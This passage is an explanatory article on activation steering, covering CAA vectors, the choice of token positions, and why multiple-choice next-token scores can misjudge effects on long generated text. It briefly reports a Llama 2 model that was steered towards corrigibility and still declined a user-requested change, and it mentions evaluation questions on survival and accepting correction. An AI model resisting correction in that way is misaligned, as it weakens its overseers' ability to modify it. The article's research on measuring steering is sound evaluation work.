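# How activation steering carries through long generated text, and why next-token tests can mislead

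## What steering is and the two ways its effect is measured

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing how a language model behaves while it runs, without changing its weights, the parameters learned in training. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. Steering adds another list of numbers, the steering vector, to those activations. An operator can switch steering off between requests. Researchers have used it to raise and lower sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, hallucination and other behaviours.

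Anyone running a steering experiment must decide at which points in the text to add the vector and, separately, which part of the output to measure. Papers often describe both choices in a line of the methods section, but their results depend heavily on them.

### How a model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A decoding rule then picks one: greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the end of the sequence and the computation runs again. This is autoregressive generation. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, write the probability of a whole response $y$ of $L$ tokens to a prompt $x$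 as a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=0}^{L-1} \pi(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for a single next token. Every factor after the first depends on the response so far, which the model itself produces in free-running generation. In teacher forcing, the experimenter instead supplies a fixed text and records the probability the model gives to each token in it, so the model never continues from its own output. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used teacher forcing to run steered models over Wikipedia passages, scoring 256 next-token predictions in each.

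Inside the model, every token position has its own vector, and a stack of layers updates that vector in turn. Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model that appears throughout the steering literature, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The running vector at a position is called the residual stream, because each layer adds to it and does not replace it. In the notation of Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, a layer $\ell$ does the following to the vector $h_i$ of token $i$:

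$$\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. Attention is the part that carries information between positions, and it only looks backwards: token $i$ can draw on tokens 1 to $i$ and on nothing later. To do this the layer computes three vectors at each position, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the key at every position up to that point, turns the comparisons into weights, and takes a weighted average of the values:

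$$o(q) = \frac{\sum_j \exp\left(q^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right) v_j}{\sum_j \exp\left(q^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. A token's key therefore governs how much weight the token receives, and its value governs what it contributes.

Later text can't change a token's keys and values, so software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. When the model reaches position 500, its layers process only that position, and everything they take from the previous 499 comes through the cache. If steering changes the residual stream at one position and layer, it also changes the keys and values that higher layers compute at that position, and these changed entries stay in the cache after the steering stops.

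At the top of the stack the model converts the vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the gaps between logits matter. Adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability where it was.

### Building the vector and adding it

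Researchers usually compute a steering vector by subtracting one set of activations from another. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) took two contrasting prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate, and subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's at a chosen layer. A vector from a single pair is noisy because the prompts differ in more ways than the intended one. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) instead averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs, and their method, CAA, became a standard.

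CAA starts from questions with two possible answers. One of them asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang; answer A consents and answer B does not. The researchers append "A" to one copy of the question and "B" to the other, record the residual stream at the letter in both copies, and subtract. Over $N$ questions the vector is the difference of means:

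$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

The two copies differ by a single token, so most of what the question contributes cancels. If A always stood for the behaviour, the difference between the letters would not cancel, so *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) randomised which letter stood for it.

Some researchers instead use the direction along which the differences vary most (their first principal component), and others use the weights of a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell the two sets of activations apart. Im and Li proved that the mean difference minimises the expected squared distance between $h^{-} + v$ and $h^{+}$. It also did best in most of their multiple-choice tests. On refusal, for example, the model steered with the mean difference gave the target answer an average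 probability of 87.5%, against 79.2% with the probe's vector and 64.5% with the principal component. However, the vector that minimises the distance between activations need not be the best one for changing what a model writes.

The steering update itself is one line:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The steering strength, $\alpha$, pushes towards the behaviour when positive and away from it when negative. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, observe that most existing methods still rely on this kind of addition, although outcomes vary considerably between inputs. A value of $\alpha$ is hard to interpret on its own, because the vectors and the residual stream both differ in length across layers and models. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of the residual stream at that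 layer.

The experimenter must also choose a layer, usually by trying many. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version.

That leaves the token positions, and there are four common options:

- All prompt tokens. The vector changes what the cache holds about the entire prompt before the response begins.
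- The last prompt token only. The model computes the first token of the response from the residual stream at this position, so the push acts on that token directly and on later ones only indirectly.
- The generated tokens. Each new position receives the push as the model processes it.
- All tokens, in the prompt and the response alike.

Brief steering means steering at one token or a short run of tokens, then letting the model continue without it. Continuous steering means steering at every generated token. CAA is continuous because it adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt.

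### Scoring a single token

A next-token test measures how steering changes the probabilities of one predicted token. In the usual form the model faces a two-option question in which one answer, $y_+$, displays the behaviour and the other, $y_-$, does not. Tan and colleagues score it by the logit difference:

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_-)$$

The softmax denominator is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, leaving $p(y_+)/p(y_-) = e^{m}$. If the probabilities are normalized over only these two answers, as in Raj's version of the score, the probability of $y_+$ is $1/(1+e^{-m})$.

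Suppose an unsteered model gives a logit of 4 to the sycophantic answer and 5 to the honest one. Then $m = -1$, and the sycophantic answer has a two-way probability of 0.27. Steering raises the first logit to 5.5 and lowers the second to 4.5, so $m = +1$ and the probability is 0.73. This shift of 2 in $m$ raises the probability by 46 percentage points and makes the sycophantic answer the more likely one. If the model had started at $m = 3$, the same shift would have raised the probability by only four points, from 0.95 to 0.99.

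Because of this flattening, Tan and colleagues work with logits, which they expect to respond more linearly to changes in the activations. They measure $m$ at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a straight line and call its slope the steerability. An average slope can hide differences between inputs. When they computed the slope for each question, they found that almost half of the inputs in several of their 40 datasets moved in the wrong direction.

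The two-way score also ignores the rest of the vocabulary. A model that gives "A" a probability of 0.03% and "B" 0.01% has a two-way probability of 75% for "A", though it would almost certainly write something else. It is also unclear whether the vector pushes towards an answer's letter or its meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) held the vectors fixed and reassigned the answer letters. On a dataset of social norms, the push mostly followed the old letter rather than the old meaning.

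### Grading a whole response

In a whole-response test, the steered model writes until it stops or reaches a length limit, and then a grader scores the text. The grader is often an LLM judge, a second language model that applies a written rubric. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 for how much of the target behaviour they showed. Raj used a scale from 0 to 4 and did not tell the judge which model wrote each response or what steering was applied.

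No formula converts a logit difference into this kind of grade. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A next-token test measures one of these factors, but a 500-token answer has 500, and each token chosen changes the distribution for every later token.

### Four combinations

The choice of where to steer and the choice of where to measure are independent, and researchers have used all four combinations.

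| | Measured at one token | Measured over the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| **Steered at one token** | Tan and colleagues add the vector at the last token of a two-option question and take the logit difference between the answers | Zhu and Zhu steer the final prompt token only, and a judge labels responses of up to 512 tokens |
| **Steered at every generated token** | Panickssery and colleagues steer all positions after the question and record the probability of the answer letter | Raj steers throughout the response, and a judge grades the finished text |

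Panickssery and colleagues tested steering by measuring the probability of answer letters. Steering Llama 2 13B Chat at strength 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer, the one that accepts correction or modification, from 0.57 to 0.83 over 50 questions. Their method applies the vector at every generated token, but the test ends at the answer letter, which comes almost immediately after the question. The vector has therefore acted at hardly more positions than in the set-up of Tan and colleagues, and a multiple-choice score for a continuous method is close to a measurement of brief steering.

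Raj's responses did receive the push at every step. Across four models and 24 prompts, the average sycophancy grade was 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. After the first step, each push acts on activations already changed by earlier pushes and the text written under them.

Zhu and Zhu illustrate the opposite arrangement, in which a model is steered once and then generates a long text without steering. In their example, a user asks for the steps to synthesise isotonitazene, a synthetic opioid. The open model OLMo 3 7B, steered only at the final prompt token, begins its reply with "Sorry" and continues to refuse after the steering has stopped.

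Results from different cells of the table are hard to compare. If one paper steers a single token and scores an answer letter, and another steers continuously and grades essays, either difference could explain a disagreement between their results.

### Why multiple-choice tests became common

Much of the evidence on steering comes from the left-hand column, partly because those tests are convenient. Large collections of two-option questions about model behaviour already existed, and CAA builds its vectors from questions in the same format, so a researcher can set some aside as a test.

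The work each test takes matters more when there are many settings to compare. To choose a layer, Raj tried nine strengths at each of nine candidate layers for every behaviour and model. With 300 validation questions on sycophancy, that is more than 20,000 predictions for one model, and scoring each one takes only a pair of logits. The same search over written responses would have required generating and judging more than 20,000 complete texts.

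The score is also objective. The dataset fixes which answer counts as the behaviour, and a rerun gives essentially the same number. The score doesn't need an LLM judge, which would add its own errors. Raj acknowledges that nobody checked the judge's grades in that study against human ones.

Researchers now use multiple-choice tests partly out of habit. *Where to Steer* (2026), which proposes choosing the layer separately for each input, first uses multiple-choice data "in line with prior work". It then adds two open-ended datasets because many practical uses involve free text. Open-ended tests are needed because the two kinds of test can disagree. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres and colleagues (2024) describe a corrigibility vector that changed a model's answer to a multiple-choice question but failed once they removed the answer options.

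## Why an effect on one token can vanish, persist or grow over a long text

Next-token and whole-response tests disagree partly because the effects of steering can fade or build up over many tokens, which would happen with any model and any steering vector. A change to one token may stop mattering within a sentence or redirect everything that follows. An effect too small to notice at any single token can also dominate the text after a thousand tokens.

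### Adding up the differences between two models

Since the probability of a response is the product of its next-token probabilities, steering changes the probability of the whole text by the product of the changes at each token. Write $\pi_u$ for the steered model, $\pi$ for the unsteered one and $y_{<t}$ for the prefix, meaning everything in the response before token $t$. Then

$$\frac{\pi_u(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_u(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

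If steering makes every token of a given 500-token response 1% more probable, the whole response becomes about 145 times more probable, because $1.01^{500} \approx 145$.

That is the change for one particular response. To compare the two models over all the responses they might write, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of this ratio over texts written by the steered model. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use it to limit how far steering moves a model from its ordinary output. By the chain rule, the divergence between whole texts is a sum over tokens:

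$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_u(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi_u}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_u(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The derivation uses the logarithm to turn the product into a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. At each position, averaging the log-ratio over the next token with the prefix held fixed gives the KL divergence for that token. This divergence is then averaged over prefixes generated by the steered model.

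No term in the sum can be negative, so differences at separate tokens never cancel. An average divergence of 0.01 per token, which would be hard to see in any one prediction, adds up to 5 over 500 tokens. A typical steered response is then about $e^5 \approx 150$ times more probable under the steered model than under the original. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses the same sum to bound the total divergence when text is written by switching between two models. If the first model is used only where the two models' next-token divergence is at most $\varepsilon$, the resulting text diverges from the second model's by at most $\varepsilon$ times the expected number of tokens the first model writes.

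However, behaviour can change a lot even when the total divergence is small. Entesari and colleagues add their vectors after the last layer, just before the logits are computed, so the change doesn't reach later positions through the KV cache. Suppose such a vector acts only on the first token and changes the probabilities of "Sure" and "Sorry" from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%. The divergence at that token is about 1.76. After that, the steered and unsteered models make identical predictions when given the same prefix, so every later term is zero and the divergence over the whole text is also 1.76. But if the first word determines whether the model complies, the refusal rate rises from 10% to 90%.

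When steering continues past the first token, each vector affects its own token directly and later tokens indirectly, by changing the prefix they are generated from. Entesari and colleagues separate these two effects and prove that, for small vectors, the indirect part of the gradient shrinks with the square of the steering magnitude, while the direct part shrinks only in proportion to it. This result holds for a fixed response length and may not hold for strong steering.

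### Teacher forcing uses the wrong prefixes

The chain rule uses prefixes written by the steered model. The average is a different quantity under teacher forcing, where the prefixes come from another source, such as a Wikipedia article or the unsteered model's answers, even if the experimenter computes every per-token divergence exactly.

Suppose the divergence between steered and unsteered next-token predictions is 0.20 inside a refusal and 0.01 elsewhere. Refusals make up 1% of the prefixes the unsteered model writes and 50% of those the steered model writes. The average divergence per token is then about 0.012 over unsteered prefixes and 0.105 over steered ones, nearly nine times as much. Teacher forcing on unsteered text would therefore understate the effect here, though it would overstate it if steering made refusals rarer.

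Entesari and colleagues summed the per-token divergences over responses that an unsteered 1.2-billion-parameter model wrote to 100 prompts. The total was 47.5 with their penalty on disruptive steering and 162.2 without any penalty. They distinguish this total from the sequence-level KL, because it doesn't include changes in which prefixes the steered model reaches.

The direction of the divergence also matters. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) states the chain rule for two general distributions, with prefixes drawn from the one named first. Unsteered prefixes therefore give a true sequence-level divergence only if the unsteered model is also named first in each term. Otherwise, the result is not the sequence-level divergence in either direction.

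A similar problem arises from training, because models learn by teacher forcing on human text but must later continue text they wrote themselves. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors accumulate when a model's mistakes enter its context, and that perplexity, a standard score of how well a model predicts a fixed text, does not measure this accumulation. Researchers disagreed at the time about the size of the problem, and the models were much weaker than current ones. Perplexity's limitation still applies to steering, because a steered model can predict someone else's passage well and still write badly on its own.

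Teacher forcing is well suited to measuring the effect that steering has through the cache. It keeps the text the same with and without steering, so any difference at tokens that aren't steered directly must come through the cache. *VERS* (2026), which steers reasoning models at paragraph breaks, replayed 789 answers with and without steering and found that the altered cache entries changed later tokens very little.

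### Thresholds in greedy decoding

Greedy decoding depends only on which logit is largest. Suppose steering shifts the gap between the top two tokens by 0.2 in favour of the runner-up. If their logits were 2.0 and 1.9, the runner-up now leads by 0.1, so the model writes a different word, and every later token is conditioned on that word. If the logits were 5 and 1, the lead falls from 4 to 3.8 and the model writes the same word as before. A test that measures logit differences would show a shift of 0.2 in both cases.

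With sampling, the runner-up can be chosen without overtaking the top token. If we count only these two tokens, the runner-up's probability rises from 47.5% to 52.5% in the first case and from 1.8% to 2.2% in the second.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a flip. If $v^{(1)}$ is the leading token, $z$ its logits before the change and $\Delta z$ the change, then some other token takes the lead if and only if at least one token $v$ satisfies

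$$\Delta z(v) - \Delta z(v^{(1)}) > z(v^{(1)}) - z(v)$$

To overtake the leader, the challenger must gain on it by more than the gap between them. Du and colleagues derived this for rounding errors, but the same algebra applies to steering.

Their experiments show that very small changes to the logits can alter the generated text. They ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats, which round differently. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the typical change to a logit was about 0.026, yet 59 of 100 answers to mathematics problems differed. In 30 of those 59, the top two tokens were exactly tied at the point where the answers diverged. The rounding error built up in earlier layers was about as large in answers that stayed the same as in answers that diverged, so the closeness of the top two tokens explained the flips, rather than the size of that error.

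*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) compares a text classifier with greedy generation, which is close to the contrast between next-token and whole-response tests. Processing a text in a batch of 32 instead of alone also changes the rounding. This never flipped the classifier's label when one label had a clear lead. In greedy generation, it flipped a token within 14 steps on all three prompts tested, and 91 to 119 of the 128 tokens ended up different. The prompts were selected by their margins, so three out of three is not an estimate of how often this happens. The results differ because a classifier makes only one decision, while a generating model makes many and each token it picks becomes input for the later ones.

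Different words do not always mean different behaviour. On a set of programming problems, Du and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote identical text in the two formats only 26.2% of the time, but its programs had the same test outcome on 97.6% of problems. Steering is larger than rounding noise and has a chosen direction, so the token changes it causes should favour the target behaviour more often. Counting changed tokens would still exaggerate how much the behaviour has changed.

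### A two-state example

The example below is an illustration with invented numbers. It treats each position in a response as being in one of two states: either the text is showing some behaviour, such as flattery, or it isn't. From one token to the next, text outside the behaviour moves into it with probability $a$, and text inside moves out with probability $b$. If $p_t$ is the probability that the text is in the behaviour at token $t$, then

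$$p_{t+1} = (1-b)\,p_t + a\,(1-p_t) = a + (1-a-b)\,p_t$$

The probability settles where $p_{t+1} = p_t$, which gives a long-run share of $p^* = a/(a+b)$. Subtracting $p^*$ from both sides and repeating the step $t$ times gives

$$p_t - p^* = (1-a-b)^t\,(p_0 - p^*)$$

The effect of a one-time push therefore decays by the same factor at every token, with a half-life of $\ln(1/2)/\ln(1-a-b)$ tokens. For example, two kinds of text might both show the behaviour half the time without steering, but the state changes often in one ($a = b = 0.01$) and rarely in the other ($a = b = 0.0005$). Brief steering at the start raises the probability of the behaviour from 50% to 90% in both.

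| | $a=b=0.01$ | $a=b=0.0005$ |
|---|---|---|
| Excess immediately after the push | 40 points | 40 points |
| Half-life of the excess | about 34 tokens | about 693 tokens |
| Excess after 100 tokens | 5.3 points | 36.2 points |
| Excess after 500 tokens | under 0.01 points | 24.3 points |
| Average excess over the first 500 tokens | 4.0 points | 31.5 points |

A test at the first token gives the same result in both cases, but a judge who grades 500 tokens by how much flattery they contain would find a slight effect in one and a large effect in the other. The cases differ in how readily the text changes state, which can't be measured at one position. If $a$ and $b$ are both zero, the push lasts to the end of the response. A choice of language may come close to this, since a model that begins its answer in French will usually finish in French.

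Continuous steering changes the rates themselves. Suppose it raises $a$ from 0.01 to 0.03 and leaves $b$ at 0.01. The long-run share then rises from 50% to $0.03/0.04 = 75\%$. Starting from 50%, the probability is only 51% after one token, but most of the 25-point rise happens within 50 tokens. When steering stops, the share returns towards 50% with the old half-life of 34 tokens.

In the text that changes state rarely, tripling $a$ from 0.0005 to 0.0015 also raises the share to 75%, but more slowly. The share is about 58% after 200 tokens and takes about 1,600 tokens to come within one percentage point of 75%. An experimenter who cuts responses off at 200 tokens would therefore measure only about a third of the long-run effect.

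Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, use a continuous version of the same idea. Their quantity $s_t$ is how far the model's activation at token $t$ points in the desired direction, in standard deviations from its typical value:

$$s_{t+1} = \phi\, s_t + (1-\phi)\,\beta_0 + g\,m_t + \eta_t$$

Here $\phi$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the current deviation that carries over to the next token, $\beta_0$ is the level without steering, and $\eta_t$ is noise. The switch $m_t$ is 1 if token $t$ receives the push and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is the effect of one push. A single push contributes $g$, then $g\phi$, then $g\phi^2$, and so on. Pushing at every token adds these contributions, eventually raising the level by $g/(1-\phi)$. This is twice the effect of one push if $\phi$ is 0.5 and fifty times if $\phi$ is 0.98. Eshraghi and colleagues assume this equation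 to prove that their method of deciding when to steer is stable, and they note that the proof does not cover real decoding. Measuring how much carries over in practice requires experiments on both brief and continuous steering.

### Rare events over many tokens

Some behaviours matter if they happen even once, such as printing a password or inventing a legal citation. If the chance at each token is $q$, the chance of at least one occurrence in $n$ tokens is

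$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If steering raises $q$ from 0.001 to 0.003, the change at one token is 0.2 percentage points, which would count as no effect in most next-token tests. Over 200 tokens, the same change raises the chance of at least one occurrence from about 18% to 45%. The difference peaks at about 38 points around 550 tokens, then shrinks because long unsteered responses nearly always contain an occurrence too. At 2,000 tokens, the chance is 86% without steering and almost 100% with it. Steering triples the expected number of occurrences at every length, so a judge who counts occurrences and a judge who marks only whether there are any can reach different conclusions from the same texts.

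Rounding errors show how small chances of divergence at each token can add up. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) compared ordinary greedy decoding with a faster method that checks several guessed tokens at once. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but round differently. With a small Qwen model, 32% of 150 outputs had diverged by token 64 and 60% by token 128. A constant chance of about 0.6% per token would give 32% by token 64 and 54% by token 128, which is within the reported 95% interval of 52% to 67.5%. All the recorded first divergences happened where the top two logits were within 0.375 of each other, and only about 11% of positions were that close. The constant rate is therefore an average over many tokens with almost no chance of diverging and a few with a substantial chance.

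Averaging over prompts is more dangerous. Suppose the per-token chance is 0.01 on one prompt in ten and zero on the others. The average is still 0.001, but the chance of an occurrence in 200 tokens is 8.7%, less than half of what the formula gives for a uniform rate. Tripling the rate on the affected prompts raises it only to 10.0%, because those prompts already produced an occurrence 87% of the time. Tan and colleagues found that steering effects differ greatly between inputs, so extrapolating from an average next-token score risks this mistake.

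### What these models leave out

In the two-state example, the next state depends only on the current one. A language model's attention can reach any earlier token in its context, so a claim in the first sentence can reappear 600 tokens later, after several paragraphs that don't mention it. The transition rates can also change over the text. Refusal is usually decided at the start of a response, and a repeated phrase can make the next repetition more likely. With fixed rates between 0 and 1, the effect of a one-time push can never grow beyond its initial size, but it can grow if each occurrence raises the chance of the next.

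Treating the entire context as the state restores the missing memory. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) describes a language model with a window of $K$ tokens this way. The next context then depends only on the present one, as in the two-state example, but there are vastly more states. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a window of only ten already allow about $10^{45}$ contexts. For simpler text models with a fixed window, *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives two conditions that together make the long-run frequencies independent of the starting point. Every context must be reachable from every other, and the text must not cycle with a fixed period. The effect of a brief push would then eventually disappear, but this is little help in practice because it could take far more tokens than any response contains.

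The assumption that every push has the same effect also fails. In the linear equation of Eshraghi and colleagues, the choice of which tokens receive a fixed number of pushes doesn't affect the average behaviour. But in their experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that choice made a large difference. When they could steer only a small share of tokens, choosing those where the model was furthest from the target behaviour moved the output two to three times as much as choosing at random.

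The two-state example also doesn't show whether the effect of a push is stored in the words already written, in the altered cache entries, or in both. Zhu and Zhu, who measured how long brief steering lasts, say that their behavioural experiments cannot distinguish an altered internal state from the influence of the generated text.

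## Where next-token tests give the wrong answer about whole responses

Next-token and whole-response tests can disagree even if the effect of steering never fades or builds up. Most next-token tests use multiple-choice questions, and steering may act differently when the model writes an open-ended answer. If so, extrapolating over more tokens won't correct the score, because the test measured steering on a different task.

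### Steering with and without answer options

Pres and colleagues gave an early example in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They used a CAA vector to steer Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility, while a system prompt told the model never to let its user change it. They asked whether it authorised a change that would make it speak more formally. The steered model chose "Yes, I authorize this change" when given two lettered answers, but without them it said it could not change its tone "without proper authorization", even though the user had just asked it to. The open reply starts with general remarks about the model's programming and declines only in its last sentence, so we can't tell from it whether the steering effect was weak from the start or wore off.

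This is one prompt with one sampled reply in each format, and Pres and colleagues don't print the unsteered model's replies. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao and colleagues made a larger comparison, applying published CAA vectors for three behaviours to the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. The multiple-choice test had up to 50 questions per behaviour. In the open-ended test, the models wrote responses of up to 100 tokens with steering at every token, and three LLM judges graded each response from 0 to 10. Human graders checked 180 of the 918 responses, and their scores correlated at 0.93 with the LLM judges' scores.

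| Behaviour | Change in multiple-choice score | Change in judges' grade (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Increase | +1.60 (0.84 to 2.44) |
| Refusal | Large increase | −0.13 (−0.54 to 0.18) |
| Sycophancy | −0.48 | +1.11 (0.57 to 1.75) |

A researcher who relied on the multiple-choice scores would have kept a refusal vector that had no measurable effect on the generated text and discarded a sycophancy vector that worked. However, the two tests followed different protocols and didn't always use the same steering strength, which may explain part of the disagreement. The models are also small and date from 2023.

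A single written response can also mislead. In another example, Pres and colleagues steered the same 7-billion-parameter model towards myopia, a preference for short-term rewards, against a system prompt that called it farsighted. The user's message offered a new car now or a better one in a year, and ended with the unfinished sentence "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". The steered model continued with "latter option" and chose to wait, so a judge who read only this text would record no effect. But steering had greatly changed the probabilities for the first word of the continuation. "Latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, while "shorter" had 0.10 and "short" had 0.06. None of the unsteered model's ten most probable words favoured the short term.

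Their sampling rule kept only the most probable words that together make up 90% of the probability, which here were those four. After rescaling, the model would pick "latter" about 41% of the time and one of the short-term words about 59% of the time. The researchers happened to draw "latter". Twenty samples would probably have included about a dozen short-term openings, so the problem was the number of samples rather than the use of written text. This is again a single example, and nobody checked whether a response that began with "immediate" would recommend taking the car now.

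The next-token measurement was more informative in the myopia example because the token came from the sentence the model was writing, whereas the answer letter in the corrigibility example belonged to a different prompt.

### What the answer letter measures

A change in the probability of an answer letter could come from a change in the model's judgement or from a preference for the letter itself. Gao and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these causes using NormBank, a dataset of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. For example, cooking on a boat is expected for the chef and taboo for the engineer. The prompt gave a scenario, then the options "A. taboo", "B. normal" and "C. expected", then the word "Answer:".

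They built each vector from the activations at this last position. To steer from taboo towards expected, they subtracted the average activation for taboo scenarios from the average for expected ones. But at that position the model is about to write "C" for expected scenarios and "A" for taboo ones, so the vector can encode "write C instead of A" along with anything it encodes about social norms.

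They then froze the vector and changed which label each letter stood for. Suppose A now means expected, B means taboo and C means normal. Write $\Delta s(o)$ for the change that steering makes to the log-probability of letter $o$. The two explanations predict increases in different quantities:

$$\text{old letters: } \Delta s(\mathrm{C}) - \Delta s(\mathrm{A}), \qquad \text{meaning: } \Delta s(\mathrm{A}) - \Delta s(\mathrm{B})$$

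Under the original key, the old-letter effect and the meaning effect are identical, and averaged 4.63 across four models and three pairs of labels after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. Under the new key, the old-letter effect was 3.00, which multiplies the odds of the old target letter against its rival by about 20. The meaning effect was −0.33, so steering made the correct new letter slightly less likely relative to its rival. Across the five alternative keys, the old-letter effect ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 and the meaning effect from −0.97 to 2.18.

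Further tests traced this effect largely to the option letters. When the researchers shuffled the options, the effect followed the letters more than their places in the list. Replacing A, B and C with X, Y and Z reduced the effect in Mistral 7B from 4.68 to 0.97, and using 1, 2 and 3 reduced it to 0.32. When the researchers took the vector from the end of the scenario, before the model had seen any options, the effect nearly disappeared. They also split the original vector into a part that strongly affects the letter logits and a remainder. The first part made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the effect with the original letters.

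Other multiple-choice results may reflect meaning rather than letters. In every example used to build these vectors, C stood for "expected", whereas Tan and colleagues randomised the letters to avoid this problem. The main experiment also applied the vectors about three-quarters of the way through each model. Halfway through, the vectors followed meaning slightly more than letters, and CAA researchers usually steer Llama 2 7B earlier still, at layer 13 of 32. One of the four models, Qwen, followed meaning more than letters when the researchers varied the key, the symbols and the order together. On Social Chemistry 101, another dataset of social judgements, the average effect followed meaning under all five alternative keys, perhaps partly because the vectors for that dataset mostly came from middle layers.

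Answer letters can also be a poor guide to what a model writes without steering. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the text that instruction-tuned models, those trained to follow requests, went on to write. It found that the first-token method "heavily misrepresents the text output". The method was also more sensitive to prompt format and more biased towards particular options. The paper warns especially about sensitive questions, where a model is likely to refuse. This matters because many of the usual test questions for steering ask whether a model wants to survive, gain wealth or accept correction.

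The first-token method made more sense for earlier models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that researchers ranked the probabilities of the answer options because base models such as GPT-3 followed instructions poorly, which often made their written answers impossible to interpret. This reason is much weaker for instruction-tuned models. The models in that study generally scored better on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, when the researchers graded the written answers. First-token scores can therefore underestimate a model's knowledge as well as mispredict its written answers.

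### Recognising a situation and acting on it

Many next-token tests ask a model to classify something, but users often care about what it does. A vector could change the classification without changing the action. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested this with the realisation effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of a share they still hold, than after a loss they have settled by selling.

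Walsh and Barkett computed a vector from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was settled. The activations of Gemma 3 4B clearly contained this information, since in 91% of new pairs the settled version lay further along the vector than the open version. They then steered the model on 648 prompts that asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating from 1 to 5.

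The median change in the wager was zero at all five strengths tested. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs at the four positive strengths, but it also rose by 12 francs when the vector was reversed. If the vector had controlled risk-taking, reversing it should have lowered the wagers. Some steered responses broke the required format, and only about 480 prompts gave usable numbers both with and without steering.

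For comparison, they asked the model to label each situation as settled or open and scored the two labels by their probabilities. Steering towards "settled" raised the share of situations with that label from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%. Unlike the wagers, the labels moved in the expected directions, but the shift was small and the model's accuracy stayed near 52%, about the level of guessing.

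This is limited evidence that next-token tests mislead. The labelling test used a different vector from the wager test, and some of its prompts contained the instructions twice by mistake. The wager was only a couple of numbers, so the study did not test long text. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a vector that shifts a label will shift the decisions that depend on it.

Tests of actions can also mislead. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) steered models on a card game and a balloon-pumping game that psychologists use to measure risk-taking. Taking more risk means turning over more cards or pumping more times. A vector built from instructions to produce a large quantity, with no mention of risk, moved the card-game score by 2.9, compared with 1.9 for a vector built from instructions about risk. In the balloon game, the figures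 were 1.5 and 0.55. An apparent increase in risk-taking could therefore be a tendency to give bigger numbers. Researchers need controls like this one and the test with reassigned letters in whichever format they use.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

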